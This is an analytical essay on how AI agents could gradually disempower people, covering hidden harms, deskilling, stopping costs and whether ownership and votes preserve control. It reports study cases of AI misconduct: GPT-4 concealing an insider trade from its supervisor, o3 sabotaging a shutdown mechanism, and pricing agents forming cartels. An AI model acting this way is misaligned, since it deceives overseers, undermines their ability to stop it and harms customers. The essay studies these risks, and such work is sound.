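Suppose a software company gives its programmers AI agents, and the amount of code they write triples. The company releases only a quarter more programs, and customers don't download any more programs than before. A manager who measured only the amount of code would think output had tripled.

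The extra code might be harmless. Some of it could improve existing programs or belong to unfinished projects, and people have only so much time to try new software. The manager could also compare the amount of code with releases and downloads to avoid being misled. That kind of comparison is harder in fields where nobody counts the results, such as giving advice or choosing suppliers.

Even a firm that tracks quality as well as volume can miss a loss of variety. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Ju and Aral (2025), who found that AI assistance raised the volume of work per person by 50% and improved the quality of the writing, but made the results much more alike.

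Sales figures can also hide the harm in the vending and pricing experiments. In the two-firm market described earlier, moving from competitive prices to the joint monopoly price raises total revenue by about 1%, from $139 to $140 per period, but customers buy 23% fewer units. Someone who looked only at revenue would think the market was healthy. A statistics office that adjusted for the higher price would record the fall in output, but it would have no particular reason to blame the pricing agents.

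Customer ratings can be misleading too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and appeared to send the AI's words unchanged. Some people who had sent messages like these later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

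Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential for severe distortion of a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, and the mix of users giving ratings may have changed.

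Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that judged its assistant by ratings would have missed the problem, and training the assistant to get better ratings might have made it worse. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply like to defer to an assistant. The study looked at individuals, mostly in personal matters such as relationships and health, and usually measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. It doesn't show that managers rate misleading agents highly, but it is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as proof that nothing is wrong.

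### Approval without judgement

Having a person approve the important decisions, as many firms would say they do, catches a mistake only if that person can recognise it. A purchasing manager with 400 orders a day to approve has 72 seconds for each one, even if she spends her whole eight-hour day on them.

More time to review an agent's work would not always be enough to find its mistakes. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by the technology executive Tony Bader, describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each makes the final choice, but the software has already selected which options and evidence they see first. If an agent reduces 100 suppliers to three and leaves out the best one, the director can study those three all afternoon without discovering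 the mistake.

People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they could have spotted the error themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%.

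These were trained people doing a familiar task, and they had the same scan as the supposed AI system. A manager who approves a supplier from a one-page summary has less information. She may also have to justify rejecting a recommendation but not following one.

Firms can find out whether approval has become a formality by asking reviewers to make a judgement before they see the agent's suggestion. The rate at which reviewers overrule the agent is harder to interpret, because a very low rate could mean either that the agent is excellent or that reviewers are not checking its suggestions.

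### Incomplete reports

Reviewers often rely on the agent's own report of its work, so they can miss a problem that the report omits. For example, an agent might leave one month's invoices out of a company's accounts and present the total as complete, and a manager reading that report would have no reason to doubt the figure.

In tests, agents have also deliberately hidden information. In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues (2023, cited in Catalini et al.), GPT-4 traded shares in a simulated market. It made an illegal insider trade and then hid the real reason for the trade from its human supervisor, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

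Agents can also interfere with controls. Catalini and colleagues cite tests by Schlatter and colleagues (2025), in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs while working on maths problems. When its instructions told it to allow itself to be shut down, it sabotaged the mechanism in only 7 of 100. Schlatter and colleagues mainly blamed training that rewards finishing the task, rather than self-preservation. If an agent switches off an alarm, the people who rely on it get no warning, whether the agent wanted to hide something or just finish its work faster.

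These were tests of older models in artificial settings, so they are very little evidence of how often agents do such things at work. Researchers found both problems because they were looking for them. A firm that buys an agent to save money on staff may not have anyone whose job is to check for such problems.

### How people find hidden harm

Hidden harm often comes to light, sometimes because of the damage it causes. Catalini and colleagues mention Zillow, a US property company whose pricing model led it to pay too much for houses. Zillow owned the houses, so the losses appeared in its accounts, and it closed its house-buying business in 2021. Competitors can also expose some problems. If two coat companies keep their prices 30% too high, a third can make money by selling coats for less, unless its pricing agent also learns to avoid a price war.

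Outsiders can detect even tacit collusion if they have the right data. German petrol stations must report their price changes to a public authority. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this data to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. In places with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. The researchers didn't need to find an agreement or read the software's code, but they did need detailed price data, and few industries publish every price they charge.

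Journalists and courts have also been effective. In October 2022, the news organisation ProPublica reported on RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords across the United States. Tenants began suing within weeks, and the US Justice Department brought its own case in August 2024. It alleged that competing landlords had shared private data through the software, which gave its lawyers something to prove that they would lack in a case of purely tacit collusion. Prosecutors are also holding firms more responsible for their use of such tools. In May 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

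AI agents may be easier to investigate than people. A company can keep everything an agent reads and writes, and run the agent again from any point to see what it would have done with different instructions. Fish and colleagues used this method to show that worries about price wars raised prices. Nobody could rerun a human manager's decisions this way. AI monitors can also read far more of these records than people can, and the AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught almost every cheat.

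To catch this kind of harm, a monitor needs access to the agents' records, a description of what to look for, and someone who will act on its findings. The agents in Vending-Bench Arena left written evidence of their cartels, but a customer who paid $3 for water could not read it, and an owner who could read it would also have profited from the cartel.

Harm can also take a long time to discover. The Justice Department sued RealPage 22 months after ProPublica's report, and the German study was published seven years after the pricing software became widely available. By then, landlords and petrol stations could still change how they set their prices. In an economy that depended on its agents, a delay of several years could mean that people discovered the harm only after they could no longer practically replace the agents that caused it.

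## Why might the transition become impossible to reverse?

People who discover that AI agents are doing serious harm may still be unable to stop using them, for four reasons. They may have lost the skills to do the work themselves. They may have the skills but depend on markets and machines that no longer function without agents. A firm or country that could manage without agents may lose too much to rivals that keep them. Even if it could bear that loss, owners, users or laws that protect the agents may prevent withdrawal.

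None of this makes reversal physically impossible. Whether it is realistic depends largely on what it would cost.

### How the cost of stopping grows

A simple model shows why a few years' delay could matter so much. Assume that once people hand work to agents, their own capacity to do it shrinks by 10% a year. If they stop using the agents, they need three years to recover, and until then they go without the output they can no longer produce. Measured in years of the economy's total output, the cost of stopping is:

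delegated share × lost capacity × 3

Suppose agents do 20% of the work in year 2 and their share grows steadily to 80% in year 10.

| | Delegated share | Lost capacity | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Year 2** | 20% | 19% | 0.11 years of output |
| **Year 5** | 42.5% | 41% | 0.52 years of output |
| **Year 10** | 80% | 65% | 1.56 years of output |

Stopping the agents in year 2 would lower output by about 4% for three years, roughly the depth of the US recession of 2007 to 2009. Stopping them in year 10 would lower it by 52%, about twice the fall in US output during the Great Depression. If the agents do harm worth half a year's output, stopping them is worthwhile in year 2 but not by year 5. In year 10, the lost output would be worth three times the harm.

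These numbers are invented, and the result depends most on the assumption that the harm stays the same size. If the harm grew in proportion to the delegated share, it would equal two years of output by year 10, and stopping would still be worthwhile. The cost of stopping rises almost fourteenfold between year 2 and year 10, so people get trapped only if the harm grows more slowly than that.

The decision to stop also depends on how far ahead people look. A harm that costs a tenth of output every year does not add up to more than 1.56 years of output until its sixteenth year. A government thinking only about the next election would therefore not accept the cost of stopping, even if one planning for the next generation would.

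The lost output also depends on how quickly people lose capacity. If they lost 2% a year instead of 10%, stopping in year 10 would mean losing only 0.44 years of output. The formula also overstates the loss because it treats all the delegated work as if agents had been doing it since the start. If agents took over 10% of the work at the start of each of the first two years and 7.5% at the start of each year after that, the loss in year 10 at the 10% rate would be 1.03 years of output, which is still twice the harm.

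Finally, in the model, people stop using either all the agents or none. If all the harm came from a quarter of the delegated work, stopping only the agents that do that work would cost 0.39 years of output in year 10, which is less than the harm.

In this model, the cost rises smoothly, but Sahoo (2026) suggests in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that there may be a threshold. Sahoo argues that government institutions lose their experts through repeated crises until they fall below a critical level of capacity. Rebuilding would then compete for money with AI systems that give better immediate results, so no sensible institution would pay for it. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach this point within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with some safeguards. But these estimates come from equations that Sahoo chose without data from real institutions,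 so they illustrate the argument more than they support it.

### Do people really lose their skills?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

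That is a fall of about a fifth within a few months, much faster than the model's 10% a year. But this was not a randomised trial, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The doctors also did more examinations in the second period (1,382, including those with AI) than in the first (795), so they may have been more tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues did not test whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without AI.

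Some skills survive automation better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, but they had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A purchasing manager might similarly remember how to place an order but struggle to judge which supplier will still be reliable next year.

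People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a quiz afterwards, they scored 50% on average, while the others scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill needed to check an agent's code. However, some of the programmers with AI had asked it to explain things as they worked, and they did well in the quiz. The experiment covered a single short session, so it can't show what happens over a career.

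### The missing juniors

Even if today's experts kept all their skills, they would eventually retire, and there might be too few new experts to succeed them. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "Missing Junior Loop". Juniors become experts partly by doing routine work, which firms automate first. By saving money on juniors, firms stop producing the people who could later check the agents' work or take it over.

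Catalini and colleagues express this as an equation for how the stock of human expertise, S, changes each year:

change in S = δ × E^γ × (P + σV)^(1−γ) − d × S

E is time spent in education, P is practice on real work, and V is practice in simulations. On a scale from 0 to 1, σ measures how realistic the simulations are, and γ measures how much the skill depends on theory rather than practice. δ is how quickly people learn, and d is the share of expertise that disappears each year.

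The formula multiplies education by practice, so neither can fully replace the other. Without practice, people gain no new expertise however long they study.

Suppose education stays the same, there are no simulations, and automation removes 90% of juniors' practice. For a practical skill with γ = 0.3, people gain new expertise at 20% of the old rate, and the stock of expertise eventually settles at 20% of its old level. For a more theoretical skill with γ = 0.8, it settles at 63%.

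The decline is easy to overlook because it is slow. If 5% of expertise disappears each year, practical skill is still at 69% of its old level after ten years and 49% after twenty. A firm that stopped hiring juniors might not notice a shortage of experts for a decade, and would then need many more years to train new ones.

Experts also help make themselves unnecessary. When they correct an agent's mistakes, they create examples that developers can use to train a better agent. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". Refusing this work achieves little, because another expert will probably do it for the pay.

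Some data on hiring fit this account. In August 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen) used US payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. But technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, which may explain part of the fall. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations.

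Earlier automation gives some reason to doubt that juniors will stop becoming experts completely. When spreadsheets took over the arithmetic that junior accountants did by hand, the juniors moved on to work that required more judgement, and the profession still produces senior accountants. The Missing Junior Loop would be a bigger problem if agents took over that work too, but a junior who spends every day looking for agents' mistakes may still learn a lot. Catalini and colleagues assume the relationship between practice and expertise and do not measure it.

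### When the system needs the agents

A company could keep expert buyers on its staff and still be unable to return to human buying if its suppliers no longer had anyone for them to negotiate with. The coat company's textile mills, for example, might now let their agents change prices every minute, and no longer print a catalogue or employ anyone to answer the phone.

The volume of work is another obstacle. If a company's agents make 100,000 decisions a day and a person would need five minutes for each, replacing the agents would take more than 1,000 people. The company could manage with fewer people if it made fewer decisions, such as by setting prices once a month. But it would need time to reorganise, and it might already be shipping thousands of coats when it decided to stop using the agents.

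It is hard for people to take over suddenly from software, even conventional software, as Southwest Airlines found in December 2022. A winter storm left its crews scattered across the United States, and its scheduling software could not keep up. Staff tried to match crews to planes by hand and over the phone, but new cancellations kept undoing their work. Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights and recovered only after flying about a third of its timetable for several days.

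In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to fix many of the crashed computers in person. Staff at some airports wrote boarding passes by hand. Delta Air Lines had no such substitute for the software that tracked its crews, and it cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

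Lost skills were not the main problem in either case. Southwest's schedulers knew their jobs, but the airline had become too large and complicated to schedule by hand. These failures are good evidence that a sudden withdrawal can be very expensive, but much weaker evidence about a planned withdrawal, because an airline with two years' notice could hire more schedulers and simplify its routes.

Many companies now protect themselves by using more than one AI supplier. Messer's *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026) reports that the share of enterprises using at least three families of AI models has risen from 68% to 81%. But those models may still depend on the same data centres. The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026) describes a day when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all stopped working because they shared cloud infrastructure.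 Having three suppliers also doesn't help a company that needs to operate without any AI.

### When the best models disappeared

In June 2026, the US government accidentally tested how much people depended on the most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the government, citing national security, ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, but its older models stayed available. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had added new safeguards, and that Fable 5 returned the next day.

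Developers mostly seem to have carried on with other models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Total traffic rose from 29 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) in the week of the withdrawal to 32 trillion in each of the next two weeks. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% to 17.6%. The share of GLM, a family of Chinese models, rose from almost nothing to 6.7%.

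The figures show no sign that people took the work back from AI, but they are a poor test of whether people could have. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and the research firm Forrester judged that companies had not yet built it deeply into their systems. GLM also gained users partly because its makers released a cheap new version, GLM-5.2, four days after the withdrawal. Removing every capable model from companies that had relied on them for years would be a much harder test.

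The episode counts against a simple version of the irreversibility claim. Anthropic said the withdrawn product was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, yet it became unavailable the day the government gave the order. A government can act this quickly when one company runs the model on computers that the company controls. It couldn't withdraw GLM-5.2 this way, because anyone can download that model and run a copy.

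### Why nobody can leave alone

As in the earlier example of 20 competing firms, a firm that restored human review while its competitors did not would lose much more than it gained. It might also have trouble finding anyone to trade with. A clothing company that went back to human buyers would need mills with human sellers, and a mill won't hire a sales team for one customer. If half the clothing industry went back at once, the mills would have a reason to hire sales teams.

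Countries face similar pressure. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states protect their relative power because no higher authority guarantees their safety. They also expect AI agents to do the work of a skilled workforce, which would make a country's economic strength depend increasingly on how many advanced AI chips it had. A country that gave up its agents would then become weaker than its rivals, even if its citizens were content with a lower income.

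Losing access to a foreign model may make a country want more AI rather than less. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to a preview version of Mythos during the June withdrawal, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* concludes that countries that lose access have a strong incentive to build their own advanced models or turn to less restrictive partners.

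Countries have sometimes withdrawn from a technology together. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that refused to join, which made staying out less attractive. But manufacturers could switch to substitutes at a modest cost. If the only substitute for AI agents were people who had lost the necessary skills, each country would have a much stronger reason to cheat on an agreement to give up the agents.

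### Who would object to stopping?

Owners would have a reason to object to a reversal, because the value of their companies would depend partly on the profits they expected agents to earn. Pension funds own many of the shares in these companies, so ordinary savers could lose money too.

Users may also object to losing an AI system, even after a short time. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported that 54 security professionals and vendors signed an open letter within two days of the June withdrawal. They argued that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous while adversaries were advancing quickly. They also pointed out that other models had similar abilities, so their letter is better evidence of opposition than of dependence.

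Some users resist because they are attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when only about 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. The protests delayed the withdrawal by six months, and the users who objected could switch to a newer model rather than do without one.

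Institutions could resist withdrawing agents even if the agents had no devoted users. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) compares a society run by AI to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make them well. If agents usually decided better than people, institutions would start to treat human judgement as a risk. For example, a hospital's insurer might refuse to cover a doctor who overruled the agent. Krook offers an argument rather than data, and assumes that the AI acts in people's best interests. If agents were doing hidden harm, the insurer's rule would be just as hard to change, because the agent's record would still look better than the doctor's.

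Legal rights for AI systems would add another obstacle. If an agent had a right to continue existing, its owner might need a court's permission to switch it off, and a government that wanted to stop millions of agents might face millions of cases. No country gives AI systems such a right today, and in the US, Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating them as legal persons. This is the most speculative of the four obstacles, and the others don't depend on it.

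### Companies that changed their minds

Several companies have already reversed a decision to replace people with AI. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. The reversal was only partial, because the assistant still handled most enquiries.

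Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more fully and more quickly. In July 2025, it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The workers' union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was asking staff to work overtime. In August, the bank apologised and told the 45 workers they could keep their jobs.

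These cases show that companies can admit a mistake and correct it, but the conditions were unusually favourable. At most a year or two had passed, and plenty of people still knew how to do the work. Customers could talk to a person as easily as before. The harm also fell on the company itself, through complaints and overtime, so it had a commercial reason to change course. These reversals correspond to around year 2 in the stopping-cost model. No company has yet given up capable agents after relying on them for ten years.

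Older examples from outside AI better show what a late reversal looks like. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2006 because satellite navigation had made the skill seem unnecessary. It started again in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. The nine-year gap did little lasting damage because textbooks still existed and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject.

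The US nuclear weapons programme had much more trouble remaking a secret material called Fogbank. It stopped making Fogbank around 1989 and needed it again in the 2000s to refurbish old warheads. By then, most of the people who had made it had left, and they had kept few records. The programme spent $69 million on the problem and delivered its first refurbished warheads about a year late. Engineers eventually discovered that the material depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients. Their modern process had been removing the impurity, which the original workers had not known was important.

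The Navy could relearn its lost skill from people who had kept it up, while the weapons programme had to rediscover its own. Both succeeded, but each had to restore only one skill while the rest of the economy worked normally. People trying to stop using agents across an economy would have to restore thousands of skills at once.

### Could AI help people relearn?

Capable AI might make that much easier than in the past. Catalini and colleagues suggest that people could practise in realistic simulations once the routine work has gone. In their equation, a junior whose practice fell from 1,000 hours a year to 100 could make up the difference with 900 hours in a perfect simulation, or 1,800 hours in one half as useful as real work. Firms would get no useful work from those hours, so somebody would have to pay juniors to practise. Catalini and colleagues have not tested whether such training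 would produce experts who could supervise agents.

An experiment with students suggests that an AI's design strongly affects how much its users learn. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) followed almost 1,000 high-school students in Turkey during maths lessons. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice exercises than those without AI, but 17% worse in an exam where nobody could use AI. A second version of the chatbot gave teacher-prepared hints instead of full answers, and students who used it did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

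*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a trial at Harvard. Physics students learned more than twice as much with a carefully designed AI tutor as in a class with human teachers, and usually in less time. But these students were learning physics with known answers. A future purchasing manager would have to learn which suppliers to trust in a market that only agents understood, and the agents might also have to build the simulation used for training.

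People might also distrust a tutor based on the same model that had caused the harm. They could use a different or older model, or keep the agents that worked well and replace the rest. If they could build better agents and tell that they were better, they might not need to relearn much of the work. This would undo the harm while leaving the work to AI agents, and people would still need enough expertise to judge the new agents.

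Faster learning would reduce the output lost by stopping, but in the model, stopping would become worthwhile only if people could recover in less than about a year. If AI tutors cut the recovery time from three years to eighteen months, stopping in year 10 would still lose 0.78 years of output, more than the harm, which is equivalent to half a year's output.

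## Would ownership, votes or faithful agents keep people in charge?

People might not need to take work back from AI agents if they could still direct the agents. Shareholders rarely do the work of the companies they own, and few voters could run a ministry. If owners, customers and voters kept their power, people could accept a transition they couldn't reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues expect this power to fade. Their argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI system to seek power or deceive its owner. It has six steps:

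1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they will. Markets have also served human traffickers, and states have seized property and murdered their own citizens.
2. People influence these systems in two ways. They steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because the systems need their work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate people and to avoid enraging them.
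3. AI could remove that need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left the rest to people. If AI can do nearly everything, deliberate steering also gets weaker. A strike achieves little when the employer has other workers.
4. Where a system already rewards harm, such as selling people things they can't stop using, AI will earn those rewards more efficiently.
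5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both governments and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same.
6. If the economy, culture and the state all drift away from people together, people end up unable to command resources or influence what happens.

The first two steps describe the present, and they are fairly convincing. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and that workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. The third step depends on how capable AI becomes. Even if that step is right, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because some people have influence without being needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete hard for their votes. The argument therefore depends on whether ownership, spending and voting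 would still give people influence if they had nothing else left.

### Do owners keep control?

The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that ownership could keep people in charge. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Owners need no special skill, because they can have AI invest for them. Competition doesn't obviously shift property to AI either, since owners can let agents make money as fast as possible and still keep the proceeds. If agents did earn wages, developers could quickly create more of them, until their wages barely covered the cost of the computers they ran on. Governments could also tax those wages at more than 50%.

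Ownership would protect people who own a lot, but most people don't. US wealth is far more concentrated than US income. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients of 0.75 for wealth and 0.42 for income before redistribution. If AI took over all essential work, they expect nearly all income to go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. Davidson also expects a small group to hold economic power, but sees no reason why that group would not be human.

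*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, casts doubt on whether even large owners would keep their position. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Factories and railways needed huge investments, so aristocrats were in an ideal position to own the new economy, but within 100 to 200 years they had at most a minor role.

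Millidge gives several reasons why some of the new industrial wealth went to people other than the landowning aristocrats. The most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and industrialists who started with far less grew rich much faster. Aristocrats could not buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that paid for their expansion out of their own profits. Landlords also knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent to match, but they had little idea what a factory on the same field would earn.

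Millidge argues that even a 1% leak would eventually dilute the original owners' share to almost nothing. But the size of the leak matters enormously. Suppose people start with all the wealth, the economy doubles ten times, and human owners lose a fixed part of their returns to AI systems, which keep and reinvest it:

| Part of returns lost to AI | Human share of wealth at the end | Growth in human wealth |
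|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 95% | 974-fold |
| **10%** | 60% | 613-fold |
| **50%** | 6% | 58-fold |

With a 1% leak, the economy would have to double about 138 times before people owned less than half of it, which would multiply its size by a 42-digit number. Millidge thinks established owners now capture less than half of new wealth, which would be at least as bad as the last row.

This history is good evidence that today's rich could lose their place, but much weaker evidence that AI would take it, because the newcomers who displaced the aristocrats were people. Wealth can pass to AI systems only if they can keep what they earn, and today's agents can't legally own anything. Millidge sees little direct commercial reason to build agents that work for themselves, and expects such agents to come from mistakes, malice or a slow extension of autonomy.

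Millidge's remaining reason is that owners know too little to control companies, which would be true even if people owned everything. Investors know much less about a company than its managers do, and they usually own shares in too many companies to study any of them closely. In practice, ownership does little more than protect them from the worst abuses. Agents would widen this gap in knowledge by working faster than managers and in industries that investors understood even less. Owners could collect dividends for years with no real say in what the company did.

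Kulveit similarly points out, in reply to Davidson, that Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another commenter objects that British kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I was executed after a civil war with Parliament, and James II was deposed. The objection is a good one because it suggests that formal owners fight back when they see someone taking their power. Control could be lost peacefully only if the owners were contented, as they might be if their wealth had grown 58-fold.

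### What would customers steer?

Customers direct the economy by spending money, which most of them earn by working. Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and the rest goes to owners of capital. Suppose also that the richest tenth of people get a tenth of the wages and nine-tenths of the income from capital. Everyone else gets 58% of the country's income. If wages fall to 5% of income and each group keeps the same share of wages and of capital income, everyone else gets 14%.

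If the economy has also grown tenfold, people outside the richest tenth have more than twice as much to spend as before. But the richest tenth now have 86% of the income, so companies have much less reason to care what anybody else wants. A coat company would still sell coats to ordinary people, but it might design its shops, prices and products around a few very rich customers.

Spending by companies could matter even more than spending by the rich. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy in which almost all activity, such as building data centres, supports AI itself. Davidson replies that if people control all the disposable income, the economy will build computers only to the extent that they eventually help provide what people want. A commenter suggests that agents could get around this by blurring the line between business expenses and their own consumption, for example by buying more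 computing power than a job requires. Such an agent would own nothing and have no income to tax, and only effective review would reveal the waste.

Customers also need to know what they want. Kulveit objects that economists tend to treat people's preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, a company may find it cheaper to change what customers want than to satisfy them. Davidson thinks people harmed in this way would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. That is plausible for something like addiction, which damages the addict, but less so for the belief that people should hand as much as possible to AI. Someone who acts on that belief may get richer, while the loss of human influence is spread across everyone.

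### Votes in a state that doesn't need taxpayers

Votes don't depend on wages or wealth, so voters could still tax the owners of AI and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens would lose their economic influence over the government, while the government would gain influence over them by paying their income. People would also depend more on the state to protect their property. Without wages, everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may go hungry if the pension is lost, whereas a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living.

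Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them "rentier states", and the usual examples rely on oil revenue. Their rulers need to bargain less with taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of tax revenue in rich countries, so the shift away from taxing work could be large.

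The evidence from oil states is mixed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make them more authoritarian. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) replied that the harmful effect began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies. If that is right, it matters a great deal whether AI profits go directly to the government.

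Some democracies have escaped the pattern. Norway had universal suffrage for more than half a century before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. It now puts its oil revenue into a public fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value each year. Botswana discovered diamonds soon after independence and has held regular elections ever since. In 2024, the party that had governed for 58 years lost an election and gave up power peacefully. These cases suggest that institutions can survive a windfall, and most countries that lead in AI already have competitive elections, though China does not.

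But neither Norway nor Botswana could do without its people. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay tax on their wages. Even a dictator with unlimited oil money needs human soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could replace soldiers and police too, and could predict protests before they grew. An AI-rich state could therefore be much freer to ignore its citizens than any oil state has been. It could also be a pleasant place to live. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of the best case as "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where people without capital have almost no chance of affecting the wider world.

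In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026), who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, gives another reason to worry about democracy. He starts with two groups of workers whose differences became obvious during the Covid-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could work from home because they mostly received, interpreted and sent out information. "Caretakers" had to go out to look after people, places or things. In principle, AI could learn to do any job that a person can do entirely over the internet, so the networkers are the ones at risk.

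Motors replaced muscles, but electric communication made human brains more useful by letting people manage large organisations from a distance. The number of educated office workers grew enormously in the 20th century, which Myerson thinks may have helped democracy to spread. AI could reverse the process by making administration cheap, which would allow a few people to direct much larger organisations.

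A ministry with 10,000 officials has 10,000 people who might question an illegal order or report it to a newspaper. If a minister and 50 advisers ran it with AI agents, far fewer people could refuse such an order. Voters could still replace the minister, but the next one would inherit the same power. Myerson recommends strengthening the local foundations of politics, but says all current predictions about AI's social effects, including his own, are informed speculation.

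His analysis supports only part of the case for gradual disempowerment, because a few people would still be in charge. Caretakers would also keep their jobs at first, so governments would still need them until robots could do that work too.

### Would faithful agents be enough?

Critch argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that people could lose control even if intent alignment made every agent faithful to its owner, because some processes carry on regardless of who takes part in them. For example, if one person in a group walking to a restaurant stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going, no matter who was leading, and that person catches up. Critch thinks competition works similarly, so correcting one company or one AI system would not stop the economy from displacing people.

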